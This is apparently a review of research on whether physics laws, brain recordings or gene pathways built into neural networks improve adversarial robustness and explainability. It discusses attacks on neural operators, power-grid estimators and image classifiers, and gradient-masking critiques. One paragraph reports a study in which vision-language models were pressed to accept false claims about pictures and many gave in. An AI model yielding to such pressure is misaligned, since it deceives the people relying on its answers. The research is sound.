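Suppose a drug's concentration halves in an hour. A model correctly predicts that a starting value of 10 will fall to 5. An attacker then changes the starting value in the input to 11, for which the correct prediction is 5.5. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, distinguishes three ways to measure the resulting error:

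| Measure | Model now outputs 5.5 | Model still outputs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model's original output | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance from the original correct answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance from the correct answer for the new input | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the last measure shows which model solved the problem it was given. Calculating it requires running a reliable solver again for every changed input. In one fluid-flow example, Sun found a change that raised a neural operator's loss on this measure to about 7.6 times its original value.

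However, a model can solve the new problem correctly and still mislead its user. If the real starting concentration was 10, the prediction of 5.5 is wrong for the patient. The drug's decay equation can't reveal this error, because both starting values are possible.

### False readings in a heat exchanger

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that physically admissible changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error of neural operators from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

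Four operators were trained on 1,236 simulations of a heat exchanger. The 102 inputs were the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet and the heating at 100 points along the wall. The operators predicted pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. Every altered input had to stay within one standard deviation of its average in the training data.

The detailed results are less dramatic than the summary. Fewer than 1% of 102 inputs means one input. With one input changed, no model's error exceeded 40% in any of the 310 test cases, and errors exceeded 30% in 9% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. The 63% figure came from changing more than one input to S-DeepONet, the most vulnerable model. With three inputs changed, S-DeepONet's error exceeded 30% in 94.5% of cases.

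These errors measure how far each model's output moved from its original output, so they include any correct response to the new input. In three of the four models, every successful single-input change altered the inlet speed or temperature. Pressure losses in fast flow grow roughly with the square of the speed, so raising the inlet speed from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, both within the permitted range, would increase the real losses by about a quarter. Random changes within the same limits seldom caused large errors, but an input chosen at random from the 102 is rarely one of the two most influential.

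Even so, the study shows that ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal how well a model withstands attack. All four models had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on unmodified inputs, yet they differed greatly under attack. A standard statistical check of the outputs missed every successful single-input change but caught most changes to three or more inputs, with 0 to 28% passing.

One model, POD-DeepONet, could only output combinations of 32 patterns found in the simulations. Its errors exceeded 30% in 24.5% of cases with one changed input and 29.6% with ten. Roy and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the restricted output, which comes from patterns in the data rather than a physical law. PGD with 100 steps succeeded against this model in only 0 to 6% of cases, while a search without gradients succeeded in 34%, a gap that is a warning sign of gradient masking.

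All four models learned from simulations alone, without an equation in the loss, so the study can't show whether adding one would have protected them.

### Attacks on networks trained with the equation

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, come closer to testing that question. Their basic model was a DeepONet trained only to satisfy an equation and its boundary and starting conditions, without any solved examples. They compared it with a version that had adversarial training and with their own method, StablePDENet, and used the correct solution for each changed input to measure the error. The table shows the average error before and after the smaller of two changes they tested:

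| Equation | Physics loss only | With adversarial training | StablePDENet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 1.2% → 54.0% | 2.0% → 5.3% | 2.3% → 2.7% |
| Poisson (shape of a loaded string) | 6.6% → 791% | 2.6% → 4.1% | 1.5% → 2.6% |
| Burgers (a steepening wave) | 6.4% → 43.4% | 7.3% → 15.1% | 7.2% → 9.6% |
| Helmholtz (a steady vibration) | 32.6% → 34.7% | 9.0% → 8.6% | 6.5% → 6.1% |

Real heat flow smooths out small disturbances, but the basic network did not, even though it had learned from the heat equation. Per unit of change in the starting temperatures, the correct solution changed by 0.11 and the network's prediction by 9.6, about 86 times as much.

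A likely reason is that training enforced the equation only for certain inputs. The starting temperatures in training formed very smooth curves, while the attack could add jagged changes from one point to the next. The Helmholtz test supports this explanation, because its changes were made of the same ten smooth waves as the training inputs, and the basic network's error barely rose.

StablePDENet adds another penalty to adversarial training, which in slightly simplified form is

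(change in the violation of the equation)² / (size of the input change)²

Penalising every change in the output would instead teach the network to ignore real physical effects. The equation also provides a training signal for every altered input without another run of the solver. Sun objects that nearly satisfying the equation doesn't guarantee the correct solution, especially when the solution changes over time.

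Huang and colleagues designed the input changes to fool the basic network and reused them on the other two models. They describe this as a comparison on identical inputs, not a worst-case test. The results therefore don't show how well StablePDENet would withstand an attack designed against it, which might find much larger errors.

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, defended a DeepONet without putting an equation in its loss. They used Burgers' equation and allowed 600 simulations for each training strategy. The errors, again relative to the correct solution for the changed input, were:

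| Training strategy | Error on unmodified inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Smooth and randomly disturbed inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Extra simulations where the model was weak | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Extra simulations and an input filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The simulator, which supplied the correct answers for the disturbed inputs, was the only source of physics. The filter, a layer that compresses the input, contains no physical law. Most of the improvement came from better-chosen examples. Training and the final test used the same family of disturbances, and each result came from a single run. Roy and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary.

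### Falsified measurements in a power grid

*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) presents a power-grid estimator that addresses false but physically consistent inputs. Grid operators need to know the voltage at every bus, or connection point, and the angles that describe the timing of the alternating current. The estimator infers these from the power measured at each bus. Its loss combines errors in these estimates with violations of the power-flow equations.

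Falas and colleagues trained the estimator on 14,822 clean snapshots of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid. The weights on the four loss terms changed during training, with a safeguard to keep the physics terms from becoming too weak. They then tested the estimator on falsified measurements from three areas of the grid, under two levels of constraint on the attacker, and measured its errors against the grid's true state.

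The average error was 55% lower than with fixed weights, and lower in all six combinations of area and constraint. It was also 72% lower than in a version that used the estimator's final weights throughout training. How training balances the physics and the data clearly affects the error. But every comparison model had the power-flow equations in its loss, so the experiment can't show that adding those equations improves robustness.

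There is also reason to doubt that the equations provide the protection. The falsified measurements closely matched a possible but false state of the grid, just as outflows of 4 and 1 satisfied the water balance. A network that applied the equations perfectly would tend to output that false state. The estimator presumably also relied on what it had learned about normal grid states from the clean data to stay close to the truth. During training, the physics terms dominated for about the first 20 passes through the data, and the data terms dominated after that.

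The simulated attacker knew the grid's structure and tried to make the false state as different as possible from the real one, but did not target the neural network. An attack designed to maximise the estimator's error would be a harder test.

### When the encoded law is wrong

A mistake in the encoded knowledge can be harder to notice than a false measurement. Suppose a drug's true decay rate is k = 0.5 per hour, but someone enters k = 1 in the equation used in the training loss. If the only measurement is a starting concentration of 1, the network can reach zero loss by learning e⁻ᵗ. After two hours it predicts 0.135, when the correct value is 0.368. The error doesn't show up in the loss because the loss measures agreement with the wrong equation.

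McShannon and Dietrich tested this problem on three systems. One was flow in a box with a moving lid, which depends on the Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly a fluid's motion outweighs its viscosity. Changing this number from 400 to 800 lowered the average training loss from 0.0088 to 0.0071, but the solution differed by 71% from that of a network trained with the correct value. A search over other wrong values found a difference of 128%. Burgers' equation was much less sensitive, and tripling the viscosity changed the solution by only 8%.

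Some of the larger differences probably reflect chance in training. In single runs, changing the Reynolds number from 100 to 90 altered the solution by 63%, while changing it to 50 altered it by only 13%, a pattern that the wrong physics alone is unlikely to explain. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact percentages, since a low loss doesn't show that the equation used to calculate it is correct.

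McShannon and Dietrich first tried six checks, none of which was reliable in all cases. They then calculated how much each trained network violated the equation for a range of parameter values. In the drug example, the violation for the learned solution is (k − 1)e⁻ᵗ, which is zero at k = 1 rather than at the intended 0.5. The same method detected networks that had been trained with a Reynolds number of 150 instead of the intended 100. The violation was smallest at Reynolds numbers between 145 and 155 for these networks, and between 100 and 105 for correctly trained ones.

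The check needs no new measurements, but the tester has to know which parameter might be wrong. Independent measurements in the training data could also expose the error. In the drug example, a measured concentration of 0.368 after two hours would conflict with the wrong decay rate.

### Constants, energy and formulas as explanations

A physical constant can be a useful explanation because people already know what it means. In the drug example, the designer can leave k unknown and let training adjust it along with the weights. If the concentration falls from 4 to 2 in one hour, the best value of k is ln 2, about 0.69 per hour. Raissi and colleagues used this approach to recover coefficients of fluid equations from scattered measurements.

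Such a constant describes the drug only if the assumed equation is right. Training would return a value of k even if the body removed the drug in some other way. The optimisation can also fail. When McShannon and Dietrich tried to recover the Reynolds number using gradients, the result depended on the starting guess.

The obvious explanation for the success of Hamiltonian networks, that they conserve energy, may be wrong. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) examined which parts of the design improved predictions on new data. It found that the benefit came from other physical knowledge, namely modelling acceleration directly and avoiding unnecessarily complicated coordinates, rather than from conserving energy. Models with looser constraints matched or outperformed Hamiltonian networks on systems that conserve energy, and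 did much better on systems that don't.

Researchers can also extract whole formulas from a trained network. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of data about the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that the laws of physics don't depend on position or direction, but they didn't supply the masses. One part of the network computed the force between each pair of bodies. A program then searched for a short formula that reproduced this part's outputs, and it found Newton's law of gravitation. The method also inferred the masses accurately.

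This is a strong case for building in knowledge to make a model explainable. One part of the network had a known physical meaning, and the network's predictions depended on that part through Newton's second law. The built-in laws also narrowed the search considerably, so the network didn't rediscover mechanics from data alone.

A correct or useful formula extracted from a network can still misdescribe what the network computes. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extracted a new formula for the concentration of dark matter from a network trained on a simulation. The formula predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did, which makes it more valuable to a cosmologist but also means that the two don't compute the same thing. Researchers can test whether such a formula explains the network by substituting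 it for the part it describes and checking whether the predictions stay the same.

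## Biology: vision models shaped by the brain

Nobody can write equations for how a person recognises a stop sign, as pharmacologists can for how fast the body removes a drug. But researchers can record brain activity while an animal or a person looks at pictures, and build the measurements into a network. Some copy the response properties of one brain area into the architecture. Others add a term to the loss that penalises the network for differing from recorded activity. Both methods aim to raise brain alignment, the degree to which a model's internal activity or behaviour matches that measured in animals or people. Researchers hope that a network that processes pictures more like the brain does will also be as hard to fool as a person.

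### How hard people are to fool

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a llama altered by an adversarial attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.015, or about four brightness levels. People still see a llama, but an ordinary network classifies it as a "Komodo lizard" with 99.6% confidence.

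Researchers usually attribute object recognition to the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that starts with the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges and stripes at particular places in the visual field. Further along the chain, activity depends less on an object's position, size or viewing angle and more on what the object is.

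But people and networks haven't faced the same test. An attacker can compute gradients from a network's weights, but nobody has the weights of a human brain, so people have mostly seen images that weren't designed to fool them. Even so, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have had some success in finding images that mislead human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each visual system may have its own adversarial images, which remain undiscovered because researchers can't easily target an attack at one observer.

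Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct attack by designing small changes to pictures that would alter the firing of neurons in the visual system of macaque monkeys. They found that these neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. If that holds generally, single neurons don't explain the robustness of primate vision, which may come from combining many neurons or from later processing. A network that copied the neurons perfectly might then be no more robust than an adversarially trained one.

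### A fixed copy of the primary visual cortex

VOneNet is the best-known attempt to put the brain into the architecture. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, designed it after comparing existing networks with recordings from primates. Networks with a hidden layer that better matched V1 were also more robust to attack, so they replaced the first layers of a convolutional network with a simulation of V1. It works in four steps:

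1. Fixed filters slide across the picture. Each is a Gabor filter, a small patch of parallel stripes that fade towards its edges, and it responds most strongly to an edge or stripe of the same angle and width. The designers draw the angles, widths and sizes at random from distributions that neuroscientists have measured in V1.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate V1's simple cells, which respond only when a stripe is in the right place. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
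3. The front end adds noise to every channel. When a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly, the number of times a neuron fires varies, with a variance about equal to the average. A channel with an average activity of 4 therefore gets noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a channel with an average of 100 gets 10.
4. A trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network expects, for example 64. Training adjusts this layer and everything after it, but never the filters.

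A complex cell tolerates shifts because it combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If their responses are a and b, the cell outputs √(a² + b²). If a stripe moves slightly and the responses change from 5 and 0 to 3 and 4, the output of a simple cell that uses the first filter drops from 5 to 3, while the complex cell's output stays at 5.

According to Dapello and colleagues, VOneNets outperformed the networks they were built from by 18%, and the best existing methods by 3%, on a benchmark that combines adversarial attacks with common corruptions. A combined score can't show how much of the gain came from adversarial robustness.

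Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the front end on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit of 8/255, attached to a small convolutional network. They also tried a substitute, the wavelet scattering transform, which passes the picture through fixed filters at several scales. Its filters come from mathematics and not from monkeys. The percentages of correct answers were:

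| Network | Unmodified pictures | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end with its own noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 front end without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with plain noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary network with adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 front end gives very little protection. Its 9.5% is better than the 0% of an ordinary undefended network, but a network that always outputs "truck" would score 10% under any attack. The original comparison with adversarial training was more favourable, which Su and Kempe attribute to an attack limit one sixteenth of the standard one. This smaller limit is half a brightness level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

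The AutoAttack column shows that noise can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack should do at least as much damage as 20-step PGD, and it does against the adversarially trained network. It does much less against the noisy networks, probably because the noise changes the gradients from one calculation to the next and can make a harmful change to the image fail in the final evaluation. The V1 front end would look slightly more robust than adversarial training if AutoAttack were the only test. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, so the lowest figure in each row is the one to use.

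By that measure the wavelet network is more robust than the one based on monkey V1, but the figure of 24.8% may be too high, because AutoAttack is again weaker than PGD, and PGD is hardly stronger than single-step FGSM, which leaves 26.2%. The noise also lowers the wavelet network's accuracy on unmodified pictures by about 30 percentage points. Still, the wavelet network keeps only the general idea of striped filters at several scales and drops everything that neuroscientists measured in V1, so those measurements evidently weren't needed for this amount of robustness.

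They may matter more for corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a V1-like front end has to match the real V1 to help, but its evidence comes from noise, blur and similar effects. The two findings are compatible, since the brain evolved to see through fog and dim light rather than to resist gradient attacks.

### Two other biological defences

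The history of biologically inspired defences is another reason to wait for a second test. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) drew on the strongly nonlinear responses of biological neurons and trained networks whose units operate at the flat ends of their response curves, where a small change in the input barely changes the output. Gradient attacks failed against these networks.

In a published comment, Brendel and Bethge (2017) traced the failure to rounding. A common type of unit, the sigmoid, outputs 0.999999998 when its input is 20. Software usually rounds this to exactly 1 and then computes the slope as output × (1 − output), which gives 0 instead of the tiny true value. When Brendel and Bethge made a simple change to stabilise the calculation, the attacks succeeded.

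Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took inspiration from the eye, which moves constantly and sees most of a scene at low resolution. Their defence, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. It did well under AutoAttack. It also seemed to have human-like features, because attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as parts of the target class.

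Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the noise and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive attack techniques, they reduced the model's robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The model's readable gradients therefore did not guarantee robustness, although the two go together in adversarially trained networks.

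### Training a network to match brain recordings

The second method leaves the architecture almost unchanged and adds brain data to the loss. In 2019, Li and colleagues used recorded brain activity to regularise an image classifier and reported better robustness. Mumuni and Mumuni describe two later studies that used recordings from macaques. Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network on ImageNet and V1 recordings together, and Dapello and colleagues (2023) trained part of a network to resemble IT. The IT-trained network became more robust and made errors more like those of people, even on kinds of object that weren't in the brain data.

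Shao and colleagues used human recordings and asked which brain area helps most. Their method, called neural guidance, has three stages:

1. They took public brain scans of a volunteer who had looked at 9,841 photographs. The scanner used fMRI, which follows changes in blood flow and so measures the combined activity of a great many neurons at each point.
2. The volunteer had never seen the pictures needed to train a classifier. For each of seven brain areas, they therefore trained a separate network to predict the area's response to any picture, then froze its weights.
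3. They trained a standard image classifier with two outputs, one for the label and one for the brain response.

In slightly simplified notation, the loss in the third stage is

label error + α · (brain output − predicted brain response)²

where α sets how much the brain counts. The two outputs share all the earlier layers, so those layers have to produce features that serve both. Whether this is knowledge encoding in the narrow sense is debatable, because brain recordings are data too, although they are separate from the labelled pictures.

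The classifiers learned 50 ImageNet categories, and the main attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ limit. Under attack, all seven guided networks kept more of their accuracy than the unguided one, and the gain grew along the ventral stream. V1 and V2 gave the smallest improvements, which were similar, V4 gave more, three later areas gave still more, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) gave the most. The order was the same under FGSM, AutoAttack and two attacks with an ℓ2 limit. It was also the same on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller, and it was similar with recordings from three other volunteers.

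This is the strongest evidence for building knowledge of the brain into models because of its controls. One network learned to match the output of an untrained predictor with random weights. Two others learned to match real V1 or TO predictions for a different, randomly chosen picture, which is close to a scrambled-knowledge control. All three were about as easy to attack as the unguided network, so neither the extra output alone nor noise that resembles brain activity explains the gain.

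The controls leave open the possibility that meaningful information about the picture would work just as well if it came from a source other than the brain. The random predictor gives a target that depends on the picture but has no meaning, and the shuffled target has meaning but doesn't match the picture. The response of a higher visual area contains a lot of information about which objects are present, so a written description of the photograph might have worked just as well as a training target.

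The ranking of the areas is also open to doubt. Shao and colleagues point out that TO had the cleanest recordings and the most accurate predictor, so it may have ranked first because of its data quality. They describe TO as a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study for object recognition, which makes this explanation more plausible.

The practical size of the gain is harder to judge. Shao and colleagues divide each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unmodified pictures. A drop from 80% to 40% therefore scores 0.5, the same as a drop from 60% to 30%, although the first network is right more often in both conditions. The comparison networks include five with stronger weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, but none with adversarial training, the standard defence. The results show that guidance makes an undefended network less fragile, but they do not show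 whether it can compete with adversarial training.

The comparison with weight decay shows that guidance does more than smooth the loss. Both methods made the loss change more slowly as the picture changed, but at similar smoothness, the guided networks better resisted attacks copied from the unguided network. They also relied more on shape. Given a picture with the outline of a llama and the texture of broccoli, a network guided by a higher area was more likely to answer "llama", as people do, than one with weight decay.

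### A correlation of 0.98 that wasn't the cause

If researchers knew which property of the guided networks made them robust, they might build it in without brain scans. One candidate is a preference for certain spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies, in light–dark cycles across the image. A llama's outline is mostly low-frequency, and the texture of its fur is mostly high-frequency. Earlier work found that people depend on a narrow middle band, the "human channel", to recognise objects. Noise in this band badly disrupts recognition, while noise elsewhere has little effect.

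Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, first used attacks to measure which frequencies each network relies on. An attacker with a limited budget spends it where the network is most sensitive. They therefore attacked the seven guided networks and four controls, split each successful change into its frequencies, and calculated the share in each band. Across the eleven networks, the shares correlated with robustness as follows:

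| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that the networks' ranking by reliance on the human channel almost matches their ranking by robustness. A natural interpretation is that using the same band as people makes a network robust.

To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without any brain data and steered them towards chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled everything outside the band. The scrambled frequencies kept their strength, but their stripes no longer lined up to form edges and objects, so the network could learn only from the intact band. They then repeated the attack analysis and confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the chosen bands.

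Networks steered towards the human channel were easier to attack than ordinary ones, and the stronger version of the training made them even more vulnerable. Steering towards the lowest frequencies improved robustness a little. Steering towards both bands at once, which gave a profile closer to that of the guided networks, again reduced robustness. Scrambling only the human channel also reduced it, but by less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies. Each comparison used five training runs.

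Harm from training on scrambled pictures doesn't by itself explain the result, because the networks steered towards low frequencies also trained on scrambled pictures and became slightly more robust. The size of the effects counts against frequency as the main cause. The guided networks changed which frequencies they relied on only slightly, yet they gained more robustness than the networks steered towards low frequencies, which changed a lot. VOneNets also don't fit a simple rule that fine detail is harmful. According to Mumuni and Mumuni, removing their high-frequency filters made them easier to attack, although better at coping with blur.

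Shao and colleagues conclude that guidance changes how a network arranges pictures internally, and that the change in frequencies is a by-product. When a network places all views of a llama close together and far from all views of a lizard, a small change to one picture is less likely to move it across the boundary between them. They cite earlier evidence that copying only the coarse features of the brain's arrangement produces a similar benefit. If that is right, most of the detail in the recordings is unnecessary, and people's judgements of which pictures look alike might supply the same coarse arrangement much more cheaply.

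### Are brain-like models more robust in general?

Guidance experiments deliberately change one network, whereas a survey of existing models can show whether brain alignment and robustness go together without that intervention. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) scored 118 image models on Brain-Score, a public collection of 106 benchmarks, and measured their robustness on ImageNet with AutoAttack. Some of the benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its behaviour with people's, and the rest are engineering tests such as recognising objects at low contrast.

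Average neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest attack limit and had no statistically significant relation to robust accuracy at the two larger ones. The engineering tests explained the most, up to 27%.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. The best predictors concerned texture and shape, including how closely a model matches the responses of V1 and V2 to textures and how often it relies on shape when shape and texture conflict. This is consistent with the guided networks' shift towards shape. However, 106 benchmarks at three attack limits yield 318 correlations, some of which will be high by chance.

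The attack limits were small, at most one brightness level, because most of the models would have scored close to zero at the usual limits. The survey therefore ranks fragile models by how easily they fail. It shows that a high brain-alignment score is a poor reason to expect a model to withstand attack. It doesn't contradict the guidance experiments, because few of the models had learned from brain data and other differences between them could hide a modest effect.

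Hoak and colleagues left out all seven VOneNets in the collection because AutoAttack wouldn't run on them. They link the problem to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these models' robustness. Su and Kempe's result of 9.5% under PGD supports that suspicion, though AutoAttack's failure to run isn't evidence either way. The exclusion also removed the models that researchers had built specifically to connect V1 with robustness.

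In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They measured how well each model's image-processing part predicted fMRI responses. They then told the model something false about a picture, such as that a clearly visible dog wasn't there, and pressed it once more if it disagreed. Individual models ended up accepting between 3.7% and 99.5% of the false claims.

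The title claims that alignment with early visual cortex "shields" models from this kind of manipulation, but the evidence is weaker than that:

- Overall brain alignment had no significant correlation with giving in (−0.255, p = 0.42). For the early areas alone the correlation was −0.441. One estimate of its uncertainty excluded zero, but a permutation test gave p = 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05.
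- Of 30 combinations of brain region and type of false claim, one reached p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two.
- The smallest two models come from the same family and have similar scores for early visual cortex, 0.329 and 0.350. One accepted 98.6% of the false claims and the other 3.7%.
- Two models of very different sizes have identical acceptance rates at every stage, which may mean that they answered by habit without using the picture.

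Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their design is correlational and call for an experiment that trains models to be more like early visual cortex. They also didn't alter any pictures, so even a firm result would be about resistance to persuasion, not adversarial robustness.

### Does a brain-like network explain itself?

The V1 front end meets the three premises of the argument for explainability better than most designs. Each channel has a known meaning, such as "stripes at 45 degrees, this wide, at this spot". Training can't change that meaning, because the filters are fixed. The label depends on the image only through the front end. But this explains only the front end. A person who knows which stripes a picture contains still can't tell why the model labeled it "stop sign", because an ordinary trained network turns the stripes into objects.

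Neural guidance does not satisfy two of the premises. The brain output consists of hundreds of numbers that summarise activity in one area, most of which have no meaning a person could state. The label doesn't depend on these numbers either. The two outputs branch off separately from the shared layers, so deleting the brain output after training would not change any predictions.

Robust or brain-like networks could also be explainable less directly. If they sorted the world into the same categories as people, a person could predict and understand their answers without looking inside them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests whether networks made robust by adversarial training categorize as people do, using pictures on which two such networks disagree. To make each picture, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until, for example,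 one network was confident that the picture showed a lion and the other that it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each one.

An individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

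The two target networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each human choice, and the average score over all four networks had to be 50%. The test could still have shown that one network was consistently more human-like than the others, but none of the four stood out. In a simulation, a network with human-like category boundaries scored about 86%, and the others scored well below 50%.

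A second comparison doesn't have this constraint. Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search chose pictures on which robust networks disagree. Among the seventeen, networks that were more accurate under attack did not tend to agree more with people.

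Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training pictures, so it doesn't directly affect how the network separates lions from race cars in unfamiliar pictures. Robust networks may respond to the same edges and shapes as people but combine them into a different answer. None of the networks in this experiment had learned from brain recordings. Testing neurally guided networks on such pictures would show whether guidance brings their categories closer to people's, which a score for matching brain activity doesn't measure.

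## Biology: networks wired by genes and pathways

Databases such as Reactome, KEGG and the Gene Ontology list thousands of pathways, which are sets of genes that act together in a task such as repairing DNA. They also show how small pathways combine into larger processes. Designers can use such a database as the wiring diagram of a neural network, so that each unit stands for a gene, a pathway or a process. Biologists call the result a "visible" or "biologically informed" neural network.

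### From a database to a network

An ordinary layer connects every input to every unit. To build a pathway layer, the designer makes a mask M, a matrix with a 1 wherever the database lists a gene as part of a pathway and a 0 everywhere else. The layer computes

y = f((M ⊙ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the list of gene inputs, W contains the weights, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, b is a list of constants and f squeezes each result into a fixed range. Suppose the database assigns genes A and B to the cell cycle and genes B and C to DNA repair:

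| Gene | W (cell cycle, repair) | M (cell cycle, repair) | M ⊙ W (cell cycle, repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| B | −0.4, 0.6 | 1, 1 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| C | 0.3, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.9 |

If a tumour has mutations in A and B but not in C, then x = (1, 1, 0). Before the constants are added and f is applied, the cell-cycle unit gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the repair unit gets 0.6. Without the mask, the repair unit would get 1.1, because gene A would add 0.5. The network applies the mask in every calculation, so training can't restore a deleted connection.

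### DCell and P-NET

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma et al., 2018) introduced DCell, a neural network that predicts how well yeast grows after the deletion of certain genes, typically two. Each of its 2,526 named subsystems has several units, which take input only from smaller subsystems and send output only to larger ones. The Ideker Lab, DCell's developer, trained it on about 12 million measurements and reports significantly better accuracy than earlier approaches. Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems, about a fifth of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. Some of the mechanisms they read from the network followed simple logic rules.

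*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to prostate cancer with a network called P-NET. The study used data on 1,013 tumours, 680 of them primary and 333 from advanced, treatment-resistant disease. For each gene, three inputs record mutations, extra copies and lost copies. These inputs feed a layer of genes, followed by five layers of Reactome pathways. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units.

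P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it would give a randomly chosen advanced tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one 93% of the time. It outperformed logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also had a higher average AUC than a fully connected network with the same number of weights, although the difference was statistically significant only with 500 or fewer training samples. On tumours from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the primary ones and 80% of the metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours it misclassified as advanced were more likely to show signs that their cancer had returned.

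To find which units mattered, Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a method that divides the change in a network's output among its units. The highest-scoring genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer. MDM4, which blocks the tumour-suppressing protein made by TP53, was less expected.

They then examined MDM4 in the laboratory. In an earlier screen of 17,255 genetic sequences, cells that made too much MDM4 tended to resist the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. Disabling the gene reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by about 50 to 80%. A drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene, as MDM4's known function would suggest.

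These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but weaker evidence that the pathway wiring is useful. Strong amplification of MDM4 was much more common in the resistant tumours than in the primary ones, so a simple count could have drawn attention to the gene without any neural network.

### Do the scores survive retraining?

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET 50 more times from different random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the published one, and many units kept similar importance scores, but a significant number did not. In two of the pathway layers, the top-ranked unit in the published network ranked second in the new ones. DTox, another network of this type, was far less stable. Correlations between the scores from pairs of training runs ranged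 from 0.98 to −0.98, so some runs almost reversed the ranking found in others.

Averaging over many runs reduces this random variation, but it can't remove a bias that every run shares. A pathway unit that receives information from hundreds of genes has more to work with than one that receives it from three, whatever the disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias with two control experiments:

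- They replaced the patient data with artificial inputs that all predicted the label perfectly. Every gene was then equally informative, so any consistent difference between the units' scores had to come from the wiring.
- They kept the real patient data but shuffled the labels. The network could no longer learn anything true about metastasis, and its AUC on new patients fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

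Some units had consistently high scores in both experiments. The scores with shuffled labels were similar in scale to those with real labels and correlated with them at 0.48. P-NET already reduces the scores of genes and pathways with unusually many direct connections, but this correction misses units that many others reach through longer routes.

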